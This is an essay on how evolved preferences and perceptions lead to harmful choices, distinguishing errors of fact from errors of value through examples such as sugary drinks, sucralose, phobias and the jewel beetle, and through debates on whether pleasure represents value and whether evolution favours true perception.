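# Wrong values and wrong perceptions: how evolved judgements of what is good for survival go astray

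## Two ways a harmful choice can come about

People and other animals act on judgements of what is good for them, such as which foods to eat and which noises to flee. Natural selection shaped many of these judgements and experience shaped the rest. An organism that follows them can still harm itself, either because it has the facts wrong or because it has the facts right but wants something that is bad for it.

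A man drinks a litre of cola a day. He has read the label and knows what so much sugar does to his weight and teeth, but he enjoys the drink and keeps buying it. *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) describes how the male jewel beetle of Western Australia tries to mate with discarded beer bottles. There is nothing wrong with the beetle's drive to mate, which the species needs to reproduce, but the beetle mistakes a bottle for a mate, whereas the man knows what he is drinking.

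*Burdens of type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease attributable to sugar-sweetened beverages* (Lara-Castor, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sugary drinks accounted for 2.2 million new cases of type 2 diabetes (9.8% of new cases worldwide) and 1.2 million new cases of cardiovascular disease (3.1%) in 2020. These figures come from a model that combines diet surveys with risk estimates from earlier studies, and they do not prove cause and effect. They also cannot separate drinkers who knew the risk from those who did not, which is the difference of interest here.

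### Three stages of a choice

Dividing a choice into steps helps to sort such cases. *Neuroeconomics*, a review of how brains make decisions based on value (Rangel, Camerer and Montague, 2008), describes five. The brain represents the situation, including the available actions and inner states such as hunger; assigns a value to each action; selects one; measures how good the outcome was; and uses that measurement to improve the other steps next time. The first two steps matter most for a single harmful choice. When the brain evaluates an action by its goal, the second step has two parts, because the brain must link the action to an outcome and then put a value on it. This gives three stages: identifying the situation, predicting an action's outcome, and valuing that outcome.

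Each stage can fail in its own way. In a *perceptual error*, the agent is wrong about what is present, like the beetle that mistakes a bottle for another beetle. In a *forecast error*, the agent identifies the thing correctly but is wrong about what it will lead to. For example, a woman recognises fruit punch but expects it to affect her weight no more than water would. In a *value error*, the agent is right about the thing and its consequences but weighs them in a way that harms the agent by a stated standard. The standard must be stated because, while inspecting the bottle is enough to show that it is not a beetle, the cola drinker's weighing can be called wrong only relative to a measure such as his health, the number of his descendants or his own considered aims. Perceptual and forecast errors are both mistakes of fact, so the three stages give only two ways of going wrong.

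Identifying and weighing are separate in practice, because how we weigh something can change while how we identify it stays the same. Breslin (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Food and Human Taste*, points out that sugar should always taste sweet, but a bout of nausea after eating it can make that sweetness unpleasant.

Forecasting and weighing are harder to separate, because not every choice contains both. Rangel and colleagues describe a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and has then eaten its fill. The goal-directed system in its brain represents both that the lever brings food and how much food is worth now, so the value of pressing drops as soon as the rat is full. The habit system attached a value to the pressing itself over long training, and it still assigns the old high value. That single stored value contains no separate forecast or weight, so there may be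 no fact within the animal about which of the two is out of date. An observer can still ask what changed in the world to make the habit a bad one. The scheme therefore fits deliberate choices best, and Rangel and colleagues present their five steps as useful categories, leaving open how well they match real brain processes.

### A sweet drink with no sugar in it

Sucralose is a sweetener that supplies sweetness without calories. A soft drink made with it runs through all three stages in one mouthful.

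Identification comes first. Sweet taste begins at a receptor on the tongue, a pair of proteins labelled T1R2 and T1R3. Kowalczyk and Tworowska (2026) note in *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* that this receptor responds to both sugars and several intense sweeteners. When a drink contains sucralose, the tongue correctly detects that it is sweet. The receptor's response does not distinguish sucralose from sugar, so "this is sugar" is already an inference from "this is sweet". Whether mistaking sucralose for sugar counts as a perceptual error therefore depends on where one draws the line between perception and inference, and it is best to draw that line before naming the error.

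The forecast here is that something sweet will supply energy, which is true of fruit and honey but false of sucralose. In *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025) gave 75 adults aged 18 to 35 three drinks in separate sessions: water, water with 75 grams of table sugar, and water with enough sucralose to taste equally sweet. Blood glucose rose after the sugar but not after the sucralose. Participants were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, but no hungrier than after water, so the missing calories are enough to explain the difference without supposing that the false forecast itself increased appetite. However, brain scans showed that blood flow in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates appetite, was higher after sucralose than after either of the other drinks. Sweetness without energy therefore does have some effect that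 water lacks, even though participants didn't report it as hunger.

How much people then eat fits the same reading. *The Impact of Caloric and Non-Caloric Sweeteners on Food Intake* reports a trial in which 18 men each had a standard meal with one of three drinks and went to a buffet four hours later. They ate 791 kilocalories on average after the sugar drink, 917 after the artificially sweetened one and 942 after water. In so small a group, the difference between the artificially sweetened drink and water is too small to distinguish from chance. Kowalczyk and Tworowska likewise found no consistent effect of such sweeteners on children's appetite. It seems that a sweet taste can falsely signal calories without much effect on how people eat.

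Different systems in the same person can make different forecasts. The drinker may have read "zero calories" on the can and believe it, in which case her own forecast is correct and the false one lies in whatever responses her body ties to sweetness. The brain can also respond to a difference that the person cannot report. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing*, a review of brain-imaging work, describes an experiment in which people could not tell matched solutions of sugar and sucralose apart, although only the sugar activated midbrain regions associated with pleasurable reward. Besides the goal-directed and habit systems, Rangel and colleagues describe a Pavlovian one, which assigns value to a small set of mostly inborn responses, such as approaching a cue for food, and they expect the three to conflict often. A diagnosis should therefore name the system that drove the choice,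 since one system may be right while another is wrong.

The last step is to weigh how much the energy should count, assuming the drink does contain it. According to Breslin, human taste abilities still help the roughly one billion people with very low food security to find nutrients, while among people with easy access to rich food the same sensitivity to sugar, salt and fat has helped to cause obesity and diabetes. The weight that a liking for sweetness gives to energy can therefore be right for one drinker and out of date for another, even when they have the same sense of taste and the same drink.

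We can't tell from the amount of harm which stage failed, and errors at different stages can even cancel. A well-fed person who picks sucralose gets the pleasure but not the energy that the sweet taste led him to expect. He doesn't need that energy, so missing it does him no harm, leaving aside any other effects of sucralose. If he eats sugar instead, the forecast is correct, but he is harmed because he gives energy an outdated weight. A starving person who fills his stomach with water sweetened with sucralose is harmed by the false forecast, because he needs the energy.

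### Terms from biology and from machine learning

*Natural selection* is the process by which an inherited trait becomes more common because its bearers leave more descendants than others. It can also let a trait decay once it is no longer useful. All cats have lost the use of a gene for the sweet receptor. Breslin suggests this is probably because animals that live on meat had no need of it.

*Fitness* is an organism's expected contribution to later generations, meaning its average contribution over good and bad luck. It differs from survival, health and well-being. For example, a trait that shortens life can raise fitness if it brings enough offspring early on.

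A *proxy* is a feature that an agent pursues in place of a goal because the two used to go together. Sweetness is a proxy for energy, and *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, a review of artificial sweeteners, describes it as dependable in the environments where humans evolved. Energy was in turn a proxy for fitness. Either relationship can fail. Sucralose tastes sweet without supplying energy, whereas cheap sugar does supply energy, but getting more of it no longer reliably improves fitness.

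A *mismatch* is a trait that was beneficial in the environment where it evolved but is harmful in the present one. Calling a trait a mismatch explains how it came to be harmful, but not whether the error is in perception or in value. Both opening cases are mismatches, because beer bottles are new to the beetle and cheap sugar is new to humans, but the beetle makes a perceptual error and humans make a value error.

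The remaining terms come from computer science. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods by which an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Rangel and colleagues use it to model how animals form habits. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state.

The *reward function* is the rule that says how good each immediate outcome counts as being. A programmer writes it for a machine; for an animal, natural selection has fixed a good part of it. The *value function* is the agent's estimate of total future reward from a given situation. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the quantity it estimates is

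Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ (gamma) is a discount, normally between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a glass of cola brings a reward of 3 at once and a reward of −1 at each of the next four steps. With γ at 0.9, the total is just below zero, and the agent should not drink. With γ at 0.5, the total is a little above 2, and the agent drinks. The two agents agree on every fact and every immediate reward, but they weigh later rewards differently. A dieter looking at a dessert may face a similar conflict. Rangel and colleagues suggest that a valuation of the immediate taste and another of the long-term result may compete within the same person.

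The name "value function" is likely to mislead, because the function estimates future reward, and an error in that estimate is a forecast error. Such errors can arise when an agent has met too few situations. An agent makes a value error, by the standard of health, if it estimates future reward perfectly but its reward function counts sweetness and leaves out diabetes. Practice improves only the estimate. After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to the reward it now expects to follow, and moves its earlier estimate part of the way towards that total. The procedure takes the reward function as given and does not correct it.

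### What a diagnosis is good for

Information can change a choice by correcting a belief. The woman who thought fruit punch was harmless can learn otherwise from a label, and if she already cared about her weight, her choice should change even though her values haven't. The cola drinker already knows what is on the label and has nothing to learn from reading it again.

It is hard to say how many people resemble him. Hunter, Oza-Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Associations Between Knowledge of Health Conditions and Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Intake*, analysed a 2021 survey of 4,022 adults in the United States. Of these, 84.0% linked sugary drinks to weight gain, 78.4% linked them to diabetes, and 29.7% had them at least twice a day. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors, people who knew of the link to any one of the seven conditions in the survey were about as likely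 as those who did not to have sugary drinks at least twice a day rather than never.

That is weaker evidence of widespread value error than it seems, because the survey measured knowledge and drinking at the same time and so cannot show whether learning the facts would change what someone drinks. Knowledge was also patchy, with only 33.5% linking the drinks to heart disease and 23.9% to some cancers. Hunter and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who know the general risk misjudge their own. Such a person would answer the survey correctly but still make a forecast error about their own health. Earlier research settles little, since the studies that *An In-Depth Exploration of Knowledge and Beliefs* brings together variously found that people who knew more about the sugar or calories in drinks drank less, more or the same amount.

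Words can also change how much people like a food or drink. *The Cognitive Control of Eating and Body Weight* describes a study in which people found the same wine less pleasant when they thought it was cheap, and another in which people liked a salmon mousse much less when the experimenters presented it as ice cream. In both studies, the information was about the food or drink itself, and it changed the experience of tasting it. A warning about diabetes in twenty years' time is about a consequence, and a drinker can fully believe it while the cola tastes as good as before. When health information does affect liking, it may make healthy food less appealing. The same review cites evidence that merely labelling a food "healthy" makes people expect to enjoy it less.

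## By what standard a value is mistaken

The cola drinker's liking can be a mistake by one standard and not by another. Philosophers also disagree about how a liking can be bad. On some views it can be false, as a belief or a perception can, while on others it can only do harm.

### Four standards for one liking

Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, set out several ways to judge whether an emotion is rational. One is to check the thinking behind it against rules, such as those of logic. Another is to look at its consequences, which requires choosing an outcome to measure and an environment. The outcomes they list include well-being and *inclusive fitness*, which is an animal's own reproductive success plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. The environment can be the actual one or the one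 in which the disposition evolved, so these two outcomes give four possible standards.

The enjoyment of sex shows how far the four standards can disagree. Contraception makes a clear test because it separates sex from having children, though Sripada and Stich do not apply the standards to it. Our ancestors had no reliable contraception, so the standards have to be applied to the general disposition to enjoy sex, whether or not the sex can lead to a child.

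| | Inclusive fitness | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Environment where it evolved | Good: people who enjoyed sex had more of it, and so more children. | Mixed: it brought pleasure and closeness, but also unwanted pregnancies and deaths in childbirth. |
| Present environment, with contraception | Doubtful: people can satisfy the desire without having children. | Good for most people: they get the pleasure and can choose when to have children. |

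Whether enjoying sex is now bad for fitness depends on what we compare it with. A person with no interest in sex would probably have even fewer children, so the enjoyment does worse only than a more selective one, such as enjoying sex only when it could lead to a child. Sripada and Stich call a trait mismatched when it differs from whatever would be most adaptive in the current environment, a standard few traits meet.

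A liking for rich desserts served both fitness and well-being where food was scarce. Where food is plentiful, it harms the well-being of people who eat enough dessert to become ill. Its effect on fitness is hard to judge, because such illness often comes after people have had their children.

Sripada and Stich use inclusive fitness in the actual environment as their standard. Fitness is the right measure for one of their aims, which is to answer evolutionary theorists who doubt that natural selection would leave people with maladaptive dispositions. But they call emotions that fail this standard irrational, which can mislead. A couple who enjoy sex and want no more children may count as irrational, even though they are doing what they intend. For someone deciding how to live, well-being in the actual environment is usually the better standard. Fitness in the ancestral environment helps explain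 why a liking exists, but is not a reason to act on that liking.

### Where bad values come from

Sripada and Stich use the term *value structure* for the norms, goals and values a person holds in mind, which they trace to three sources. Genes supply some, such as avoidances that grow out of inborn fears. Individual learning supplies others through feedback from the surroundings. For example, someone who tries every flavour in an ice-cream shop learns which she likes best. If she tries several routes to work, she learns which is shortest, but this changes her beliefs rather than her preferences. Culture supplies values that people learn from one another by teaching or imitation. The three sources often work together.

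Each source can fail in two ways. In *inertia*, a value that suited an earlier environment persists after the environment has changed. In *inevitable misfiring*, a mechanism that works well overall still produces some harmful values, even if the environment has stayed the same.

Sripada and Stich use phobias as their example of inertia in genes. Our ancestors repeatedly faced certain threats, including snakes, heights and confined spaces, and an inborn fear of these would have helped them survive. A strong fear of confined spaces would have kept people out of deep caves and dense undergrowth. In a modern city, the same fear can disrupt people's lives by making them avoid lifts, underground trains and phone booths. The strength of such fears probably varies from person to person, and Sripada and Stich suspect that the range that suited ancestral conditions is a poor fit for present ones. They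 do not extend this explanation to every phobia. People could not have inherited a fear of guns from ancestors who had no guns, and the fear of spiders may come from Western culture, where people wrongly linked spiders with disease during medieval epidemics.

The phobia example is more convincing if the standard is well-being than if it is reproduction, the standard Sripada and Stich chose. They note that phobias clearly reduce well-being, whereas an effect on reproduction is plausible but very hard to test. A phobia is a value error only if the person has the facts right, as when someone knows that a lift is safe and still cannot bear to use it. Someone who avoids the lift because they wrongly expect it to get stuck is making a forecast error.

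One example of cultural inertia is the *culture of honour*, in which men defend a reputation for toughness and answer insults with violence. Such cultures have arisen in many places where people lived by herding and the state could not prevent theft. Herd animals are easy to steal, so a reputation for fighting back protected a man's livelihood. The psychologists Nisbett and Cohen argue that herders from Scotland and Ireland helped to establish this culture in the American South, where it outlasted the conditions that had made it useful.

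Nisbett and Cohen tested white male students from the South and the North at the University of Michigan. As each student walked down a corridor, a large man working for the experimenters bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Observers rated most of the southerners as more angry than amused, and the reverse was true of the northerners. In a second experiment, saliva samples showed that the insult raised cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and testosterone much more in southerners than in northerners.

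These experiments show that the reaction persists, but they measured anger and hormones, not how much harm it does. Later work by Cohen and his colleagues also complicates the diagnosis, because it found that Southerners no longer thought a man less manly for letting an insult pass but expected other people to think so. A man who fights for that reason makes a forecast error about his neighbours, and learning what they think might be enough to stop him.

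Food aversions show how a mechanism can misfire in individual learning. Rats that fall ill within 12 hours of eating a food with a distinctive flavour avoid it after a single episode, and about 30% of Americans report aversions of the same kind. This sensitivity is useful because poison is dangerous, but it also turns people against harmless food. Sripada and Stich therefore separate whether the mechanism is adaptive from whether a particular aversion is. They give no example of inertia in individual learning, but the well-fed rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit would be one.

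Cultural learning can go wrong when people copy whoever is successful or whatever is common. Copying is a good policy when trying everything oneself would be difficult or risky, but people also pick up habits that had nothing to do with anyone's success. Sripada and Stich suspect that many food taboos spread this way, although they describe their case as circumstantial. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon won't eat snake, a plentiful source of protein, even when they know it is not poisonous. Closely related groups in the same region have no such rule.

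### Whether a liking can be false

Someone who falls ill after eating a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. If the chicken was harmless, the disgust is a nuisance and also seems to be wrong about the chicken. Carruthers (2023) offers a theory in *On Valence* that would explain why. He argues that *valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a mental state, represents how good or bad something is for the organism, a view called *evaluativism*. The representation needs no words or concepts. He compares it to the rough sense of number that lets people and many animals notice, without counting, that one group is larger than another.

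His argument begins with the causes of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The brain appraises a thing before the feeling arises, and these appraisals respond to what psychologists call reinforcers and punishers. Natural selection has fixed the reward value of a *primary reinforcer*, such as food for a hungry animal. A secondary reinforcer has gained its value through learning, because it predicts a primary one. Punishers, such as injury and nausea, work in the same way. Since primary reinforcers and punishers affected fitness over long stretches of evolution, a pleasant feeling is normally a sign that something is good for fitness, or "adaptively valuable". In that sense, a feeling's valence (its pleasantness or unpleasantness) carries information about adaptive value.

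Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not false, so carrying information is not enough to make something a representation. Carruthers therefore looks at how the brain uses valence. When people make a choice, they imagine the options and tend to pick the one that feels best. Valence also guides learning. If an apple turns out to be more pleasant than expected, the brain raises the value it has stored for apples. These uses of valence benefit an animal only because valence tracks adaptive value. If pleasure had nothing to do with what was good for the animal, picking the most pleasant option would be no better than picking at random. The information that valence carries about adaptive value thus explains why it has these roles.

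The last step relies on informational and function-based (or *teleosemantic*) theories of what makes a mental state represent one thing and not another. On these theories, a signal represents a condition when the information it carries about that condition explains the signal's role. Carruthers cites two versions. Shea's requires the information to explain how the signal's role became stable, while Rupert's requires it to explain why the signal is used in the computations that guide decisions and action. Carruthers argues that valence meets both requirements and so represents adaptive value.

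Carruthers's view implies that a liking can be false, though he does not say so. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, explain that if there are conditions under which a state would be accurate, it can also misrepresent. Disgust at harmless chicken would then be inaccurate, because it represents the chicken as bad for the person when it is not. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, discusses a reason to expect such mistakes. A video game awards its player points, but nothing awards an animal points for eating an apple. The animal must infer the apple's value from its taste alone, and that inference can be wrong.

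Schroeter and colleagues, writing about emotions in general, also show how hard it is to establish that a state represents anything. Some bacteria contain magnetic structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down towards the oxygen-poor water they need. The alignment goes together with magnetic north, deep water, lack of oxygen and safety, and could be said to represent any one of these. But a mechanical account of the magnets and of the flagella that propel the bacterium already explains every movement. Schroeter and colleagues propose to credit a state with representing something only if doing so helps to explain what happens.

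The pleasure of sweetness raises a similar difficulty, because it goes together with sugar, energy and, at least in the past, fitness. If it represents energy, the cola drinker's pleasure is accurate, since cola contains plenty. It can be false only if it represents something like adaptive value. One reason to think it does is that people compare pleasures from very different sources. Someone choosing between a slice of cake and a nap weighs the two feelings on a single scale. That scale can't measure energy from food, because a nap supplies none, but it could measure adaptive value, which both could have. A sceptic can reply that the scale measures only how strongly each feeling pushes the person to act, in which case the pleasantness of a feeling need not represent anything in the world.

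### Pleasure as a command

In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward propose that a pleasant experience is pleasant because it commands its subject to get more of that type of experience, and that an unpleasant one is unpleasant because it commands its subject to get less. They call the view *reflexive imperativism*, because the command is about the experience that issues it. An order to shut the door can be wise or foolish, but it can't be true or false. If pleasure is a command, the pleasure of drinking cola can't be false either.

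A command of this kind leads to action through the brain's decision-making system. In Barlassina's example in *Valence*, the pleasure of eating a cookie commands more of itself, and the decision-making system selects another bite as the best way to get it. *Loopy regulations* (Barlassina and Hayward, 2019) describes the same loop with coffee, where the pleasure of one sip leads to another sip and so to more pleasure.

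Barlassina also uses a hot pepper to argue against theories on which the feeling is an evaluation. A man who has eaten one rushes to drink milk, although he knows the pepper has not damaged his mouth. If the unpleasantness were only a claim about damage, he should stop acting on it once he knows the claim is false. On Barlassina's view, he just wants the sensation to end. An evaluativist can answer that a feeling may persist against what a person knows, as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. But people seldom act on an illusion they have recognized, so the evaluativist must add that valence can drive action even when the person rejects the evaluation.

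*Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina, 2020) gives more cases against evaluativism. In one, a hungry woman outside a cake shop realises that she has left her wallet at home. The cake looks good to her, yet her desire for it is unpleasant. Carruthers replies that she makes two appraisals, one of the cake as good and one of being unable to get it as bad. The reply also covers Barlassina's example of a guitarist who looks forward to that night's concert. Her desire is unfulfilled too, but it is pleasant because she expects to fulfil it.

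In another case, villagers celebrate a general and a saint for saving them from bandits. Both feel proud of what they did, but the saint's pride is unpleasant because she believes that a servant of God should be humble. According to Carruthers, her deeds seem good to her, but her pride seems very bad. Barlassina had anticipated this answer and objected that the saint should then feel some pleasure as well as displeasure, whereas she feels none. Carruthers does not fully meet this objection. He holds that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so he needs to explain why the good feeling disappears instead of just being outweighed.

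Barlassina also describes a patient who looks in a mirror at the damage a dentist has done to his mouth. It looks bad, but he has had so much anaesthetic that the sight leaves him indifferent. Carruthers answers that the patient only recognises the damage, and that evaluativism is about felt badness. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless we can detect felt badness without asking whether the person feels bad.

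Moods are a harder case, because they may not be about anything. Barlassina imagines a man who wakes up miserable although nothing in his life seems bad to him. Carruthers responds that a depressed person looks at a blue sky or a bank of flowers, knows that it would normally bring joy, and feels nothing. The lack of joy then seems bad in itself, as does the listless state of the person's body. This account fits many descriptions of depression, but it does not rule out misery without an object, and Barlassina's example requires that such misery be possible.

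Barlassina and Hayward had cited a patient as evidence of such a feeling. After a stroke, he could feel no ordinary pain in his left hand, but a laser applied to it still gave him a "clearly unpleasant" feeling. Carruthers points out that their quotation from the case report left out where the patient located the feeling, which was somewhere between his fingertip and his shoulder. The feeling was therefore about a region of his body, however vaguely.

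Carruthers's own counterexample is that people find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident. If the horror were a command to have less of it, we would expect them to turn away at once. Evaluativism explains their behaviour better, because things that are very bad for us are useful to know about and so attract attention. Barlassina could answer that most of our motives do not come from valence, as he says in *Valence*, so curiosity might keep people looking even though the unpleasantness motivates them to look away. He would then have to explain why they so often say that they looked *because* the scene was horrible.

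Carruthers also argues that commands to act should involve brain areas that plan action, whereas the main signals of valence are found elsewhere, for instance in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. This argument is weaker, because Barlassina treats the command as an input to decision-making, and such an input need not come from areas that plan action.

Evolution raises a further problem for imperativism. Carruthers (2018) argues in *Valence and Value* that natural selection would favour choosing by how good the outcomes are, since how an animal feels does not in itself affect its fitness. A pleasant experience can accompany a bad outcome, so pleasantness is an imperfect proxy for a good outcome. Barlassina replies that evolution builds on what is already there, and that people already had the ability to imagine future experiences. But he admits in *Valence* that he does not know why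 pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved at all.

None of these cases settles whether a liking can be false, because the same feeling could both represent a value and function as a command. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls states with both kinds of content "pushmi-pullyu" representations, and Carruthers argues that imperativists must at least accept that valence is one of them. If he is right, a liking can be false even if it is also a command. To deny this, an imperativist has to reject his argument that valence represents adaptive value, most likely by disputing the theory of content it depends on.

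### A sweet tooth in a rich country

Suppose a well-fed woman enjoys a second slice of cake. On Carruthers's view, her pleasure represents that the cake is good for her fitness and how good it is. She doesn't need the energy, so her pleasure represents the cake as better for her than it is. The same amount of pleasure could be accurate for someone who was starving. Her mistake is more like misjudging a distance than believing a false sentence. She may believe nothing false about cake, but she still makes a value error because her feelings give the cake too much weight.

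Barlassina and Hayward hold that the pleasure of eating commands more of itself, and the eater obeys by taking another bite. If she becomes ill from eating too much, we can criticise the liking only by a standard such as health or fitness. An imperativist can still say that the command no longer does the job for which natural selection preserved it, but that failure doesn't make the command false, just as a heart that fails to do its job isn't false.

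The two views disagree more over a drink sweetened with sucralose. If it tastes just like the sugared version, it gives the drinker exactly the experience that the command calls for, so an imperativist finds nothing wrong with the pleasure, even in a starving man who fills his stomach with the drink. Evaluativism implies that the man's pleasure is false, because it represents the drink as good for him when the drink supplies none of the energy he needs. That seems to describe his predicament better, although an imperativist can say that the mistake lies in his body's prediction that sweet things supply energy.

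Neither view gives much reason to expect the woman's liking for the cake to correct itself. If the cake is as delicious as she expected, the learning process Carruthers describes has no error to correct, however little good the cake does her. Nausea soon after eating could make her dislike the cake, but diabetes years later would come too late to have that effect.

If an evolved pleasure is false, it is false about fitness, and it may still be good for the person who feels it. A couple who use contraception may have feelings that exaggerate the adaptive value of sex, but that gives them no reason to enjoy it less. A liking could also be accurate about fitness and still make a person's life shorter or less happy. Whether evolved values match moral truth is a separate question.

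### False or only out of date

Sweet food was good for our ancestors' fitness, which helps to explain why the woman likes it. One might conclude that her pleasure represents what was good for them, and is therefore out of date but not false. In the same way, an old photograph of a house is still accurate about the day it was taken.

A fuel gauge is a better comparison. Suppose a mechanic replaces a car's tank and the old gauge now reads too high. The gauge works as it does because of how its makers set it up years ago, but its reading is about the fuel in the tank today, so it is false. Similarly, valence guided our ancestors towards food that was good for them at the time. On Shea's version of the theory, as Carruthers presents it, this past benefit explains why valence represents adaptive value. On this view, whether a particular feeling is accurate depends on the food in front of the person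 now, so the woman's pleasure would be false.

The answer may change if a value's content depends on present benefit. Suppose sweetness no longer had any connection with fitness in some society. The pleasure of sweetness would then carry no information about fitness, and might stop representing fitness at all. It might represent only energy, and so be accurate again. Oddly, it would then be harder to call a liking false the more thoroughly it misled people.

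Carruthers does not choose between past and present benefit. He describes both how the roles of valence became stable and how signals update an animal's estimate of current value. But his argument suggests a way to avoid the choice, because it is about the role of valence as a whole rather than each liking separately. Even in a rich country, the unpleasantness of injury, thirst and nausea tracks things that are bad for people. As long as the system as a whole works, it can represent adaptive value while misrepresenting the value of cake. If Carruthers is right about valence, the liking for cake is therefore false and not merely out of date.

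This would still be hard to show for any particular liking. We would need to know how much the second slice of cake contributes to the woman's fitness, and effects on reproduction are as hard to measure for likings as they are for phobias. Evidence about her health would be enough to show that the liking harms her.

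## How accurate evolution makes perception, and whether values get the same check

Before blaming a harmful choice on what someone wants, we need to check whether they saw the facts correctly. Most vision scientists assume, on evolutionary grounds, that our senses are largely accurate. An animal that misjudges the width of a gap may fall into it, so natural selection should favour animals that see gaps as they are. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues quote several well-known statements of this view, which they reject. David Marr, for example, thought that visual systems had evolved to represent increasingly objective features of the world, and Stephen Palmer wrote that vision is useful "precisely because it is so accurate".

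One of Prakash's co-authors, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, used to agree. In an essay for the website Edge, he recalls assuming that a false perception would be useless. He now thinks perception is useful because it is inaccurate. Natural selection depends on reproduction, and an animal may reproduce more if it spends less time and energy on seeing the truth. Mimicry, camouflage and mating errors like the jewel beetle's show how easily otherwise thriving animals are fooled.

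*The Interface Theory of Perception* (Hoffman, 2009) compares what we perceive to the user interface of a computer. A file's icon has a colour and a place on the screen, but neither describes the circuits inside the machine. The icon is useful because it hides those circuits. On this theory, we should take our perceptions seriously but not literally. For example, someone who keeps away from a cliff edge is safe whether or not the cliff is really as it looks.

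### Senses that track payoffs

Hoffman supports the theory with simulations of evolution, which Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) describe in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Each artificial animal starts with a random rule that assigns every amount of a resource one of a few appearances. The animals forage, and those with the highest total payoff are the most likely to have offspring. The offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' rules, with occasional mutations. By the end, rules that group amounts by payoff have taken over the population, and rules that keep the amounts in their true order have almost died out.

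This result depends on how payoffs relate to the amount of a resource. Prakash and colleagues argue that the best amount is often somewhere in the middle. Too little or too much water, salt or oxygen kills an animal.

Suppose that patches of ground hold 10, 50 or 90 units of a mineral, and that these amounts are worth 2, 9 and 2 to an animal whose sense organ can show only red or green. The animal repeatedly chooses between two patches that hold different amounts, and every pairing is equally common. A sense tuned to payoff shows 50 as green and both 10 and 90 as red, so the animal picks 50 whenever it can and earns 6.67 on average. A sense that preserves the order of the amounts has to group neighbours together, for instance by showing 10 as red and both 50 and 90 as green. An animal with that sense cannot tell 50 from 90, and can average at most 5.5. The payoff-tuned animal therefore leaves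 more offspring, even though it cannot tell 10 from 90.

The ordered sense loses only because it has too few colours. With a third, it could show all three amounts differently, and the animal would also earn 6.67. Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, explain why an animal's senses might be limited in this way. Every distinction takes memory and processing, so an efficient animal should ignore differences that hardly matter, such as between a tiger and a lion, and keep those that do, such as between a tiger and a bush. In their simulations, an animal could group hundreds of states of its environment into a few dozen and lose only about 1% of its fitness. Treating tigers and lions alike makes perception less detailed, but it doesn't make it false. Marzen and DeDeo assume that if distinctions took no memory or processing, an animal could do no better than to record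 its surroundings faithfully.

*Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, by the philosopher Manolo Martínez, rebuilds Hoffman's model in more detail. It imagines animals that have four signals and choose among bananas by colour, from green through yellow to black. When yellow bananas are the most nutritious, the best ordered sense gives an average payoff of 0.4791, compared with 0.6747 for the best payoff-tuned sense. If darker bananas were always more nutritious, the best sense would be an ordered one, with an average payoff of 0.7362.

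Part of the gap between 0.4791 and 0.6747 comes from how the model makes animals choose. They must always take the banana with the highest-ranked signal, and in an ordered sense the ranking has to follow the order of the colours. An animal with such a sense therefore takes a worthless black banana over a greenish one that would have fed it fairly well. Its sense puts the two bananas in the right order, but its preference for whatever comes last is a value error by the standard of fitness. An animal with the same kind of sense that preferred the middle of the range would do better, although my mineral example shows that it could still lose when signals are scarce.

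### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof, the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, which compares two ways of using the same sensations. An animal with the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, and chooses as if that state were certain. One with the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each sensation, weighted by each state's probability, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

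In one example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3, and the best one is rare. An animal must choose between a food that gives it sensation A and one that gives it sensation B.

| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation A | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Sensation B | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

The Truth animal takes A to be the food worth 4 and B the food worth 3, so it chooses A and earns 5 on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses B and earns 6.6. Over many generations, the Fitness-only animal's descendants replace the Truth animal's.

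Both animals have the same sensations and the same correct probabilities, so the example does not show that false perception beats true perception. The Truth animal loses because it ignores every possibility except the most likely one. A forager who thinks a mushroom is probably edible, with a one in five chance that it is deadly, can leave it alone without misperceiving anything.

The theorem generalises from this example. Suppose there are *n* possible sensations. Prakash and colleagues conclude that, across all possible payoffs and all possible prior probabilities of the world's states, the chance that Fitness-only drives out Truth is at least

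(n − 3)/(n − 1)

In the proof, Truth can match the other strategy only if both rank the same sensation highest. Prakash and colleagues put the chance of that at 2/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible sensations. The chance that Truth does worse is therefore at least 1 − 2/(n − 1), which is 50% for 5 sensations and 90% for 21.

That calculation treats the two favourites as independent, but both depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. If each sensation leaves little doubt about which food is present, the most likely food accounts for most of the average payoff, and the two strategies will usually lead to the same choice. The theorem also counts every mathematically possible set of payoffs, whereas real payoffs tend to follow patterns, such as rising to a peak and then falling. We can therefore learn little from it about how often animals with good senses would gain by not seeking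 the truth.

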